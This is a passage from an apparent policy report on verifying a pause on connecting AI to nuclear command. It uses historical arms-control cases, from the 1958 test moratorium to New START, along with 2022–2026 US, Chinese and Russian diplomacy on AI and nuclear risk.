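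In 1995 governments began negotiating a legally binding protocol to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, and by the spring of 2001 the chairman had a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept visits to them, and allow investigations of suspected violations. The Bush administration rejected it in July 2001. American officials argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheater, because a weapons laboratory can pass for an ordinary one, and that they would expose biodefence work and company secrets. Supporters replied that visits could be worthwhile without proving innocence, because a cheater would have to maintain a cover story in front of experts, who might notice inconsistencies.

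This was the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe: verification would have detected too little to justify the secrets it put at risk. Another obstacle was that several governments disliked parts of the text, especially on export controls, so there was no finished agreement for the United States to veto. But the talks required consensus, so they could not continue without the United States.

Of the four cases, this one looked most like what outsiders would see during a pause on connecting AI to strategic forces. The forbidden work used ordinary equipment inside a respectable organisation, and its purpose made it illegal. The programme had tens of thousands of employees, yet it was not visible enough for a foreign government to prove a violation, which weakens the hope that large programmes will be detected. Connecting a model to a warning network might take only a few dozen people. Defectors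 supplied much of the best evidence, which supports protecting people who report violations.

More encouragingly, the United States did not restart its own offensive programme when it learned the truth, because it could deter a germ attack without germ weapons. Similarly, a state that found its rival using AI in missile warning might have little reason to copy it.

### Comparing the four

| | What a rival could see | How fast a party could reverse | Reason to comply anyway | What happened |
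|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium | Explosions in the air, but underground ones poorly | Months to prepare a series | Public fear of fallout | Held for almost three years, then ended openly |
| Presidential initiatives | Some movements, but not the contents of storage sites | Slowly for destroyed warheads, faster for stored ones | Fear of losing control of small weapons | Large withdrawals, but Russia apparently kept some warheads it had promised to eliminate |
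| Detargeting | Nothing | Seconds | Protection against accidents, at almost no cost | Unknown on the Russian side |
| Biological weapons ban | Buildings, but not their purpose | Unclear, and the Soviet programme never stopped | Little military use, in American eyes | The United States stopped and the Soviet Union expanded |

Restraint lasted longest where a government wanted it for its own sake. That is easy to claim afterwards about any government that kept a promise, so the best evidence is Bush's speech, because he said beforehand that he would go ahead alone. The United States also kept its promise on germ weapons after learning that the Soviet Union had broken its own. The Soviet Union wanted germ weapons in the 1970s and new nuclear tests in 1961, and it went ahead with both despite its promises.

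The ability to detect violations affected how restraint ended more than whether it lasted. The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing even though it knew the whole world would notice. But the United States learned of the tests immediately and could respond, which it could not do with Biopreparat, the secret Soviet biological weapons program. In *The President's News Conference* of February 1960, Eisenhower (1960) had proposed ending tests only where they could be monitored, and the 1963 treaty took a similar approach. A pause on connecting AI to strategic forces has no obvious part that would be as easy to monitor as testing in the atmosphere.

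By this reasoning, an unverified promise is most likely to hold for launch authority and least likely to hold for software that finds an enemy's missiles. This is a guess from four examples, which are too few to establish a cause. The initiatives and the detargeting agreement both date from 1991 to 1994, when relations were unusually good, so friendliness could explain the withdrawals just as well as self-interest. But the Soviet Union built up Biopreparat during the détente of the 1970s, so friendliness doesn't explain every case either.

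These four cases may also be unrepresentative, as they are well known partly for two dramatic failures. A pledge that was broken without anyone finding out would look like a success. Governments also tend to make unverified promises when they are easy to keep, and keeping an easy promise is weak evidence that inspectors are unnecessary.

The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, and Russia and China also have moratoria, although no comprehensive test ban is in force. If that counts as restraint without verification, it has lasted more than ten times as long as the pause of 1958. But it may belong in another category, because a worldwide network of sensors now monitors for explosions. Even so, the State Department remains concerned that Russia and China may not be keeping to their moratoria. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* reports that in early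 2026, accusations of secret testing led to a dispute over whether the United States should resume testing.

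## How verified agreements between rivals were built and how they ended

In 1963 the Soviet Union refused to let in even a few foreign inspectors to look for underground nuclear tests, but by 1990 Americans were X-raying Soviet missiles at the gate of a factory near the Urals. In between, negotiators and scientists slowly worked out what each side could measure and what the other could keep hidden.

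### Three inspections or seven

A small underground nuclear explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, and sometimes only a visit to the site could show which it was. After the unverified moratorium of 1958 collapsed, the United States and Britain wanted the right to make a fixed number of visits each year. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev often said that three were enough and that more would amount to spying, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a history of the talks.

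Part of the gap came from conversations held without an interpreter. In late 1962 the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, talked informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, who apparently understood him to be offering two to four inspections a year. Khrushchev accepted this supposed offer in December. Kennedy replied that Dean had mentioned only a number between eight and ten. Washington had previously wanted twelve to twenty, so each leader could believe that he had just made the concession.

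Moscow and the Western governments also disagreed about what to settle first. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, described the deadlock in a joint letter of April 1963, reproduced in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963). Moscow wanted to fix the number of inspections and leave the details for later. The Western governments, which had lowered their demand to seven, wanted to agree first on what the inspectors would be allowed to do. Their concern was reasonable, because seven visits under tight restrictions could reveal less than three with real access.

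Better instruments might have helped more than extra visits. If seismographs picked up 50 unexplained tremors a year and one came from a bomb, three visits to random sites would have a 6% chance of reaching the right one, and seven would have a 14% chance. If better seismology cut the unexplained tremors to ten, three visits would have a 30% chance. The Soviet Union offered to accept a few automatic seismic stations, but Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, warned that scientists still knew too little about Soviet earthquakes to do without inspectors.

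On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that the American envoy, Averell Harriman, saw no use in arguing. The negotiators turned to a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which needed no inspectors, and initialled the treaty on 25 July. Harriman suspected that Khrushchev wanted it mainly to isolate China.

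The treaty reduced fallout, but testing moved underground. American agencies began preparing larger underground tests that August, and about three-quarters of all nuclear tests in history have been underground. A pause on connecting AI to strategic forces could similarly shift work to connections that are harder to check if it covered only the ones that are easy to check.

### Scientists who tested the checks first

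Monitoring of underground nuclear tests improved because seismologists kept working on it while their governments disagreed. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, with members from both blocs and from neutral countries. The group could study how to exchange and interpret seismic data but had no say in whether to ban tests. It ran worldwide trials in 1984 and 1991 and began a third in 1995. Daley credits the group with two decades of work that was later used in the monitoring system of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, though he thinks AI verification is needed sooner than that.

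Their research could not settle every argument. A state can muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Daley recounts that opponents of a test ban could assume this was easy, while supporters could stress the difficulty and the consequences of getting caught.

A private group moved much faster. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismometers near the main Soviet and American test sites. By July, American seismologists were recording within about 200 kilometres of the Soviet site in Kazakhstan. They had no nuclear explosions to record because the Soviet Union was observing a moratorium. When Soviet testing resumed in February 1987, the Soviets made them switch off the instruments during each test. The Americans still learned that the ground there was quiet and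 carried seismic waves well, so nearby stations could detect small explosions.

The two governments then ran the Joint Verification Experiment in 1988. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but neither side had ratified it, and Washington suspected that some Soviet tests exceeded the limit, partly because of how they registered on distant seismometers. The rock under the Soviet site carried seismic waves better than the ground in Nevada, so a Soviet explosion looked larger from a distance than an American one of the same size.

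The Reagan administration wanted to measure explosions on site, using a cable in a hole beside the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and electrical pulses show how quickly the cable shortens, which indicates the size of the explosion. The Soviet Union preferred seismology. In August 1988 Soviet scientists brought their instruments to a test in Nevada, and in September Americans measured one in Kazakhstan. Both sides could then calibrate distant seismographs against explosions of known size.

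In 1990 the governments signed a protocol that used both methods, and the 1974 treaty took effect that December, 16 years after it was signed. By then the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test. If the checks on a pause took as long to develop, the software they were designed for would have gone out of use long before they were ready.

### A radar in the wrong place

Satellites allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to limit missiles without admitting foreign inspectors. Under the 1972 SALT I agreement they stopped building new launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of the same year restricted missile defences. Mayhew and colleagues note that both agreements relied solely on national technical means, such as satellites, for verification. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately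 hide its forces from them. A joint commission handled questions about compliance.

SALT I limited what satellites could count, such as missile silos. Satellites could not see how many warheads each missile carried. The agreement did not limit that number, and both sides went on to fit several warheads to each missile.

A large radar can warn of an attack, track satellites or guide interceptors, and a photograph may not show which job it does. The ABM Treaty therefore required new early-warning radars to stand on the edge of each country's territory and face outward, where they would be poorly placed to guide a defence of the interior. This replaced a rule about purpose with one about location, which satellites could check.

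In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in central Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory. The Soviet government said it was for tracking spacecraft, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed such radars anywhere. It also accused the United States of breaking the treaty with its own radars in Greenland and Britain. The Reagan administration called the Krasnoyarsk radar almost certainly a violation in January 1984 and a definite violation a year later.

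Members of the US Congress visited in 1987 and found an unfinished building. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to his parliament that the radar violated the treaty, and the Soviet Union dismantled it. Satellites had detected the violation before the radar could operate, which met Paul Nitze's test of adequate verification. But the Soviet Union gave way only six years after the detection, once its leadership had changed and the United States had refused to sign a new strategic arms treaty.

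The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 because it wanted to build missile defences that the treaty banned. Better verification would not have prevented this.

### Inspectors at the missile bases

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in December 1987, banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had 1,846 to destroy and the United States 846, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A total ban is easier to check than a limit because even one banned missile is a violation, so nobody has to count the rest.

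For short-notice inspections, a team of up to ten landed at an agreed airport and then named the base it wanted to see. The hosts had nine hours to take the team there. The team could stay for 24 hours, plus up to eight more if the hosts agreed, and could post inspectors at the exits so that no missile could leave. Under the inspection protocol, as published by the Federation of American Scientists, the hosts took the photographs the inspectors asked for, using instant film, and each side kept a copy.

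Inspectors could look into any building, vehicle or container large enough to hold a banned missile, missile stage, launcher or piece of support equipment, but not into anything smaller. This size rule protected most other military secrets without much argument, but no such rule could protect a command post's secrets during a search for AI.

The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the United States had carried out 245 inspection missions by June 1989 and the Soviet Union had carried out 97. These included baseline checks and visits to watch missiles being destroyed. Each side also used all 60 short-notice inspections allowed in the first three years.

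Starting 30 days after the treaty took effect, each side could also station up to 30 inspectors permanently outside one factory in the other country. The Americans went to Votkinsk, a closed city west of the Urals where workers had assembled the banned SS-20 missile. The Soviets went to Magna, Utah, where a plant had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, part of an official American history, explains that inspectors could watch the gates day and night and patrol the perimeter but could not enter the plant. This worked because finished missiles had to leave through a gate, whereas software can leave over a network.

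### Telling an SS-25 from an SS-20

Votkinsk still made the SS-25, an intercontinental missile the treaty allowed. Recent accounts exaggerate how much it resembled the SS-20. The treaty records list several differences between the two missiles, which Fujimoto and Benz call "externally identical". The SS-25 had three stages, one more than the SS-20, and its second stage was 20 centimetres longer than the SS-20's, which measured 2.87 metres. Procedures agreed in 1989 also let inspectors recognise SS-20 launchers by their six axles.

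The SS-20 and SS-25 had similar first stages and travelled in sealed canisters of similar size and weight. The Soviet Union also planned to turn some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases. American negotiators worried that a canister marked as an SS-25 might contain an SS-20, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one, so the two sides agreed to tell them apart by measuring the neutrons coming through the canister wall.

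To get reference readings, a special American team first went to one base for each type of missile in the summer of 1989. Under procedures later set out in the Federation of American Scientists' *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, the hosts presented nine canisters of each missile and the inspectors chose two. The hosts took readings at more than 70 points around each canister while the inspectors watched. The inspectors then picked one canister of each type for the hosts to open, to confirm what was inside.

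On later inspections, the team needed readings at no more than 14 points. If every reading was within 50% of the SS-25 reference, the missile passed. Otherwise, the hosts had to open the canister. The wide margin was reasonable because three warheads should give off far more neutrons than one. If all the warheads were alike, three would give a reading 200% above the reference. The inspectors could also have one canister opened at every base they checked, whatever the readings.

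The memorandum also dealt with the fear that one side's detector might be a disguised spying device. The inspecting side brought three detectors, and the host chose one to buy and study for 30 days before deciding whether to allow the others. The approved detectors then stayed in a storeroom that opened only with both sides' keys. This way of authenticating equipment is simpler than any available for computers, because a neutron counter does very little and experts can take it apart.

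### The X-ray machine at Votkinsk

American inspectors at the factory planned to use CargoScan, an X-ray machine large enough to scan a passing railcar, to see inside canisters without opening each one. A full image would have shown how the Soviet Union built its newest missile, so the negotiators limited the image to what inspectors needed to measure the second stage.

The inspectors received an image of only two strips, along the top and bottom edges of the stage, with the middle 139 centimetres left out. Each dot covered about seven millimetres, small enough to clearly show the 20-centimetre difference between the two missiles. The hosts could shield the rest of the missile and put radiation sensors on the railcar to check where the beam had gone. If it strayed, the inspectors had to erase the image and start again. CargoScan is an early example of the filterability that Daley wants for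 AI monitoring.

Despite these safeguards, Soviet officials objected in February 1990 to how the machine stored images on tape, to its operating procedures and to its X-ray safety. On 1 March they refused to let it scan a railcar carrying a missile. The car sat in an American inspection building for eight days before the Soviets took it away unscanned, and two more followed that evening. The American commander had the first canister opened and looked inside, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

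Secretary of State James Baker protested to Shevardnadze. Experts from both capitals spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes, and CargoScan, the X-ray machine, was working by the end of the month. The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* calls the episode a rare low point in carrying out the treaty. The treaty survived, partly because relations were improving and partly because, besides the X-ray machine, the inspectors had tape measures and the right to open a canister.

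### A warhead aboard a cruiser

Cruise missiles at sea posed another problem, because a nuclear missile can look just like a conventional one. The American physicist Steve Fetter explained that detectors might find the warhead without anyone touching it. All nuclear warheads contain radioactive material, and the energy of a gamma ray nearly always identifies the kind of atom that emitted it. In July 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Soviet Academy of Sciences tested the idea on the Soviet cruiser *Slava* in the Black Sea, using a cruise missile with a real warhead.

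The Americans placed a gamma-ray detector on the launch tube, directly above the warhead, and identified uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Soviet scientists flew past in a helicopter carrying a neutron detector, which registered the warhead from tens of metres away.

The gamma-ray detector gave more certain results, but only at close range. The neutron detector worked from farther away, but it could show only that something on the ship emitted neutrons, and it could miss a weapon made with uranium alone. Shielding could weaken both signals, and the owner of this warhead was not trying to hide it.

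The methods also put different secrets at risk. A detailed gamma-ray reading can reveal a warhead's mix of isotopes and hint at its design, which is why the Trilateral Initiative later wanted to put such measurements behind an information barrier. Measurements from a passing helicopter would reveal little about the design, but they could show which ships carried nuclear weapons, which the US Navy refused to confirm or deny.

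Scientists had shown that inspectors could find a nuclear warhead on a ship, but the United States and the Soviet Union did not make such inspections a treaty requirement. The American navy did not want foreign inspectors on its ships. In 1991 the two governments settled for yearly declarations of how many nuclear cruise missiles they planned to deploy at sea, up to 880 each, with no inspections.

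### How the INF Treaty came apart

The right to inspect under the INF Treaty expired in 2001, 13 years after the treaty took effect, but the ban had no end date. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. American intelligence officials said that Russia had tested it from a fixed launcher at ranges over 500 kilometres, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and from a mobile launcher at shorter ranges. Through the two kinds of test, Russia developed a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

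Russia said the missile's range was below 500 kilometres. In January 2019 it showed the launcher and container to journalists and foreign officers. American officials stayed away, arguing that nobody could tell the missile's range from a display.

Russia, for its part, complained that the launchers at American missile-defence sites in Romania and Poland resembled naval launchers that can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. Washington replied that the land-based launchers lacked the necessary software and fire-control equipment. Russia had no agreed way to check the software and rejected this explanation. The dispute is probably the closest precedent for an argument about AI in a command post, because compliance depended partly on what a computer was programmed to do.

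Ryan wrote in *After the INF Treaty* (2017) that the United States was about to violate the treaty, if it had not already. Washington gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended that August. Sixteen days later, the American military fired a Tomahawk from a naval-type launcher on land. The Pentagon said this was a different system from the one in Romania, but Russian officials could reasonably see the test as support for their complaint.

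Mayhew and colleagues conclude that governments should take such disputes to the treaty's commission early and in private, before positions harden. The advice is sensible, but American officials say they raised the missile privately in 2013, a year before the public accusation, without success. Inspections at factories and bases might have produced better evidence, though nobody knows whether Russia would have gone ahead with the missile anyway.

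### New START in numbers

Later treaties built on the INF methods. START I, signed in 1991 after nine years of negotiation, limited each side to 6,000 warheads under its counting rules and had a 74-page inspection protocol. Negotiating New START, which took effect in February 2011, required only about a year because both governments already had trained inspectors and tested equipment.

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each missile had its own identification number, and the two sides notified each other when one moved or changed status. They exchanged more than 25,000 notifications in 12 years, or almost six a day. Each side could make 18 inspections a year, and together they made 328, about nine years' worth at the full quota, before inspections stopped in March 2020.

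Inspectors could pick a missile, ask the hosts to open the front, and count the objects inside, which the hosts had covered. Göttsche and Kirchner (2017) call this indirect, because the treaty verified the missiles and bombers but included no measurement to confirm that an object was a warhead. But inspectors could show that an object was not a warhead. Sandia Lab News reports that they used neutron detectors first designed for the INF Treaty to check objects the hosts had declared non-nuclear. These 1980s detectors were still useful decades later because plutonium had not changed, but a tool for recognising AI might not last nearly as long.

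New START survived Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014, and inspections continued until the pandemic stopped them in 2020. In August 2022, six months into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to let them resume, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty. President Putin said that the West was helping Ukraine to attack Russian bomber bases and then asking to inspect them. He may have had other motives, but his complaint matches the fear that Coe and Vaynman describe, that inspections will help a rival to attack.

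Russia said it would keep to the numerical limits and continue to announce missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. The United States responded by withholding its own data and notifications. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for one more year if the United States did the same, but the two governments had not reached an agreement when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

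### What lasted and what did not

| Check | Time from signature to first use | How long it lasted | Why it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites under SALT I and the ABM Treaty | None, since they were already in orbit | Still in use | It has not stopped |
| Measuring the size of underground tests | 16 years | Under two years | The United States also stopped testing |
| Resident inspectors at Votkinsk | Seven months, and almost 28 for the X-ray machine | 21 years, first under INF and then START I | START I expired |
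| New START inspections | About a year | Nine years | The pandemic, then Russia's refusal |

The worldwide network that grew out of the Group of Scientific Experts does not fit in the table because its treaty has never taken effect. Most of its stations operate anyway. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 but kept its stations running. Automatic stations are easier to keep running than inspections, which require visas, flights and a host willing to admit the inspectors.

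Political hostility did not always end verification. Satellite monitoring continued through the worst years of the early 1980s, and New START inspections continued through six years of sanctions over Crimea. But any check that required the host country's help could stop within a day once a government decided to stop it. Almost all the checks on a pause in connecting AI to strategic forces would require that help.

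An AI pause would also lose more of its verification than New START did when inspections stopped. Almost five years after the last New START inspection, the State Department still judged that Russia was close to the limit of 1,550 warheads and might have gone slightly over it for parts of 2024. It could make this estimate because missiles and submarines take years to build and can be counted by satellite. A rival would have no similar basis for estimating what software a command post was running.

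## What Washington, Moscow and Beijing would have to trust, and steps that could build it

A pause on connecting AI to strategic forces would meet the same suspicion that President Putin voiced about New START inspections, and there would be weaker evidence to allay it. Verification could make up for some of the missing trust, but a government considering joining would have to believe several things, and inspectors could help confirm only some of them.

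### Intentions, competence, evidence and response

A government would have to believe that its rival intends to comply. Verification can replace much of this belief for as long as the checks continue. The American inspectors at the Votkinsk factory could confirm that no banned missile left through the gate, whatever they thought of the Soviet government. But they could confirm only what was true that day. Similarly, an inspection that finds no AI connected to a launch terminal is poor evidence of what the terminal's owner will do in a crisis months later.

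A rival's good intentions don't help much if it can't carry them out. A ministry might sincerely ban AI from its warning network, but a contractor could still ship an update containing a model, or a tired officer could paste sensor reports into a chatbot. A resulting false alarm would be as dangerous to the other side as one caused by deliberate cheating. Inspectors could find some of these lapses and shared test standards might prevent others, but neither can show how a particular crew will behave on a night shift. Rivals share an interest in preventing such lapses because none of them gains from an opponent's false alarm, which makes competence a more promising subject for early talks than intentions.

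Verification can reduce how much the parties must trust the evidence, but it cannot remove the need for that trust, because verification itself consists of evidence. When Soviet hosts bought one of the Americans' neutron detectors and took it away to study, they no longer had to take the Americans' word for what was inside. Cryptographic proofs could do something similar for a declared program, though each side would still have to trust that the other's list of computers was complete.

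A government also has to trust its own ability to respond if a rival cheats. The United States could give up biological weapons without knowing what Moscow was doing because it had nuclear weapons to fall back on. In the earlier stag-hunt example, a state would hold back only if it thought its rival was at least two-thirds likely to do the same. If spare submarines and decoys raised the state's payoff when cheated from 0 to 1, a likelihood of one-half would be enough. Inspections can give a state more time to respond, but they can't provide the forces it would need. China has a smaller force to fall back on than the United States or Russia, so it has more reason to want strong checks on them, but also more to lose if inspectors expose its own weak points.

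### Costly signals

In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the American political scientist Andrew Kydd defines trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. A promise does little to create this belief, because an exploitative government would make the same promise. A costly signal does more, because it is a gesture that a cooperative state would make but an exploitative one would refuse, since it would give up too much. Kydd's main case is the end of the Cold War. Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the Americans under the INF Treaty, pulled his army out of Afghanistan and announced a cut of 500,000 troops, and Western leaders gradually changed their minds about him.

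Suppose Beijing sees a 40% chance that Washington is cooperative and needs to be two-thirds sure before joining a pause. Washington then rebuilds its launch terminals so that no software can reach them. If a cooperative government would do this 90% of the time and an exploitative one 20% of the time, Beijing should raise its estimate to 75%, which is enough to join. If the step were so easy to undo that an exploitative government would take it 60% of the time, the estimate would rise only to 50%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why removing hardware is a stronger signal than switching off a program.

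A sceptic can reply that a patient exploiter will make a real sacrifice to signal good faith if the eventual prize is large enough. The observer may also attribute the gesture to some other motive. Many American officials at first thought that Gorbachev was only buying time to repair a failing economy, and Beijing could decide that Washington had isolated its launch terminals because American AI didn't work. Signals also go out of date when leaders change, and the West could not judge Putin by what it had learned about Gorbachev.

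The worst difficulty for nuclear command is that the most convincing signals tend to be the most dangerous to send. Letting a rival trace every cable into the launch network would be hard to fake, but it would also show the rival where to attack. A state could avoid this problem by no longer planning to launch on warning, which would give up a military option without revealing how its network is built. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, recommends moving away from prompt retaliation for a different reason, to lower the risk of miscalculation. But a change on paper is only another promise. To convince a rival, the state would have to change the forces themselves, for example by making its missiles take a day to prepare.

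### Small steps that invite an answer

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for rivals to start cooperating before they trusted each other at all. One side would announce a plan to reduce tension and then take a series of small steps, announcing each in advance and carrying it out on schedule. It would invite the other side to respond in whatever way it liked, but would not make the step conditional on a response. If the rival responded, the next step would be bigger. If the rival exploited a step, the first side would answer firmly and then return to the plan. No step could weaken the first side's ability to retaliate. Osgood called this graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction, or GRIT.

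Supporters of graduated reciprocation in tension reduction (GRIT) often cite June 1963, when President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as others did not. The partial test ban followed within two months. But it is hard to credit GRIT alone, because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev the previous autumn. President Bush's withdrawal of short-range weapons in 1991 also looks like GRIT, though Bush wanted those weapons gone anyway.

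Kydd's reasoning suggests a problem with Osgood's. A first step small enough to be safe may involve too little sacrifice to persuade anyone. Osgood could answer that the evidence lies in the whole series, because a state planning to exploit its rival would have to sacrifice more and more to keep up. This works for steps the rival can see, but if Washington announced that it had removed a language model from a planning office, Moscow could not tell whether it had, and so would have nothing to reciprocate.

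The United States already discloses more than its rivals, so another American disclosure might bring no response, and Congress would ask why the country kept giving information away. A step that reassures one of the three powers may also worry another. If Washington answered a Russian gesture by sharing data about its warning network, Beijing might worry that its two rivals were cooperating.

### What governments have signed or said since 2022

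In July 2022 the United States, Britain and France told members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep human control "for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends that commitment to the warning and analysis that precede a decision. Britain had promised in a defence policy published the month before to keep human political control of its nuclear weapons regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems.

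In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed only "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", which covers the decision but not the information behind it. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues that each government had already decided to keep humans in charge for its own reasons, and that the diplomats negotiated only when and how to say so. If that is right, the affirmation is good evidence that the two governments shared a preference, but not that either would accept a limit it didn't already want.

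In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command. More than 110 countries voted for it, but the United States, Russia and China did not.

| Text | What it promises or asks | Does it name AI in nuclear command? |
|---|---|---|
| Statement by the United States, Britain and France, July 2022 | Human control over actions that inform and carry out nuclear decisions | Not by name |
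| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Only by implication, in a passage about AI |
| UN resolution, late 2025 | Asks nuclear states to keep human control over command systems that use AI | Yes |
| Trump and Xi, September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents | No |
| Trump, Xi and Putin, November 2026 | A dialogue on reducing nuclear risks | No, and it does not mention AI at all |

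The September 2026 agreement came out of Xi's state visit to Washington. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, announced a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The two governments' accounts use different terms for the technology. The American version, quoted in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026), calls the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's term for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House told reporters both sides had agreed to use that term, but the Chinese bulletin uses "artificial intelligence". Berkowitz adds that nobody has explained which incidents would be serious enough to report.

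The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, this time with Putin. Their declaration, published in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), has four short points, on reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials and nuclear weapons. The last repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Croucher notes in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026) that Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev had agreed on that sentence 41 years earlier. The same point also promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that the leaders set no date for it and announced no arms control talks.

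Presidents Xi and Trump discussed AI when they met in November, but public reports do not establish whether their experts held the round of the AI dialogue due that month. An earlier round did take place, and China's commerce ministry described it as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had announced no date for the next one. The Chinese account of the presidents' meeting two days later, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes remarks by Xi on AI but describes no separate session. Trump said they had agreed that guardrails for AI were good.

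A pause would have to join AI and nuclear forces, which are therefore in separate talks. Washington and Beijing have an AI dialogue with no mention of nuclear forces, and AI is also missing from the nuclear dialogue that the three powers have promised. Finance and trade officials have led the AI talks so far, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department runs no nuclear forces, heading the American side. The subject may fit better in talks on crisis communications between the American and Chinese militaries. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two countries also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on such communications.

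### What each government wants

The Trump administration wants fewer surprises without giving up its lead. Bessent said in New York on 10 November that the talks should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He also warned that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which reported the speech, adds that Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. "Whoever wins AI wins," Trump said that month. A president who believes this might accept a ban on letting AI launch weapons, which would require him to give up little, but he would probably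 resist a ban on using AI to find an enemy's missiles.

Chinese officials have spoken more warmly about joint rules. In October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, called on both countries to "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Beijing warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation". In Shenzhen, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. Lonergan points out that Beijing also sees AI as a risk to the security of the regime and the party, so Xi's phrase could cover a chatbot that criticises the government as well as the weapons Americans might assume he meant.

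Beijing is much less willing to accept foreign verification. It has consistently rejected three-way talks on nuclear reductions, on the grounds that Washington and Moscow have far more warheads than it does. Chinese officials have long held that openness about intentions, such as their promise never to use nuclear weapons first, matters more than openness about numbers and locations. This position is self-interested but reasonable, because a smaller force depends more on secrecy. Political disputes can also halt talks without warning. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear talks with the United States over American arms sales to Taiwan, and Xi raised Taiwan again in Shenzhen.

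Russia has said the least about AI in nuclear command beyond its statement that human judgment plays "a decisive role". In UN debates on autonomous weapons, its diplomats have argued that existing international law is enough and that each state should decide for itself what human control requires. That position makes it hard to agree on a common definition that others could check. Moscow also wants future nuclear talks to include Britain and France, and it has refused to separate arms control from its wider quarrel with the West. Putin told reporters in Shenzhen that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply. Russia's main public complaint has been about American missile defences, so it would probably ask for a pause that also covered AI in tracking and interception.

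### Why governments put off rules for new technology

The three governments may also hesitate because they don't yet know what they would be giving up. Justin Canfil's *The Opacity Trap: Why States Wait to Govern Emerging Technologies* (2026) explores this reluctance, and Perry World House cites it on states' desire to keep their options open when they begin adopting a technology. A government that bans an AI targeting planner now, for example, may learn in three years that it gave up something very useful, or that it won a concession by giving up something useless. Waiting would let it find out first, but by then officers may depend on the tool.

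Perry World House thinks people often overstate such obstacles. It argues that because armed forces take years to absorb AI, an agreement reached now would apply to capabilities that "remain in flux for years rather than months". This is a good answer to the worry that any rule would be out of date by the time it took effect, but a weaker one to the wish for flexibility, since slow adoption also prolongs the period in which governments don't know what the technology is worth. A short, renewable pause would suit both arguments better than a permanent ban, because no government would have to give up a use of AI for good.

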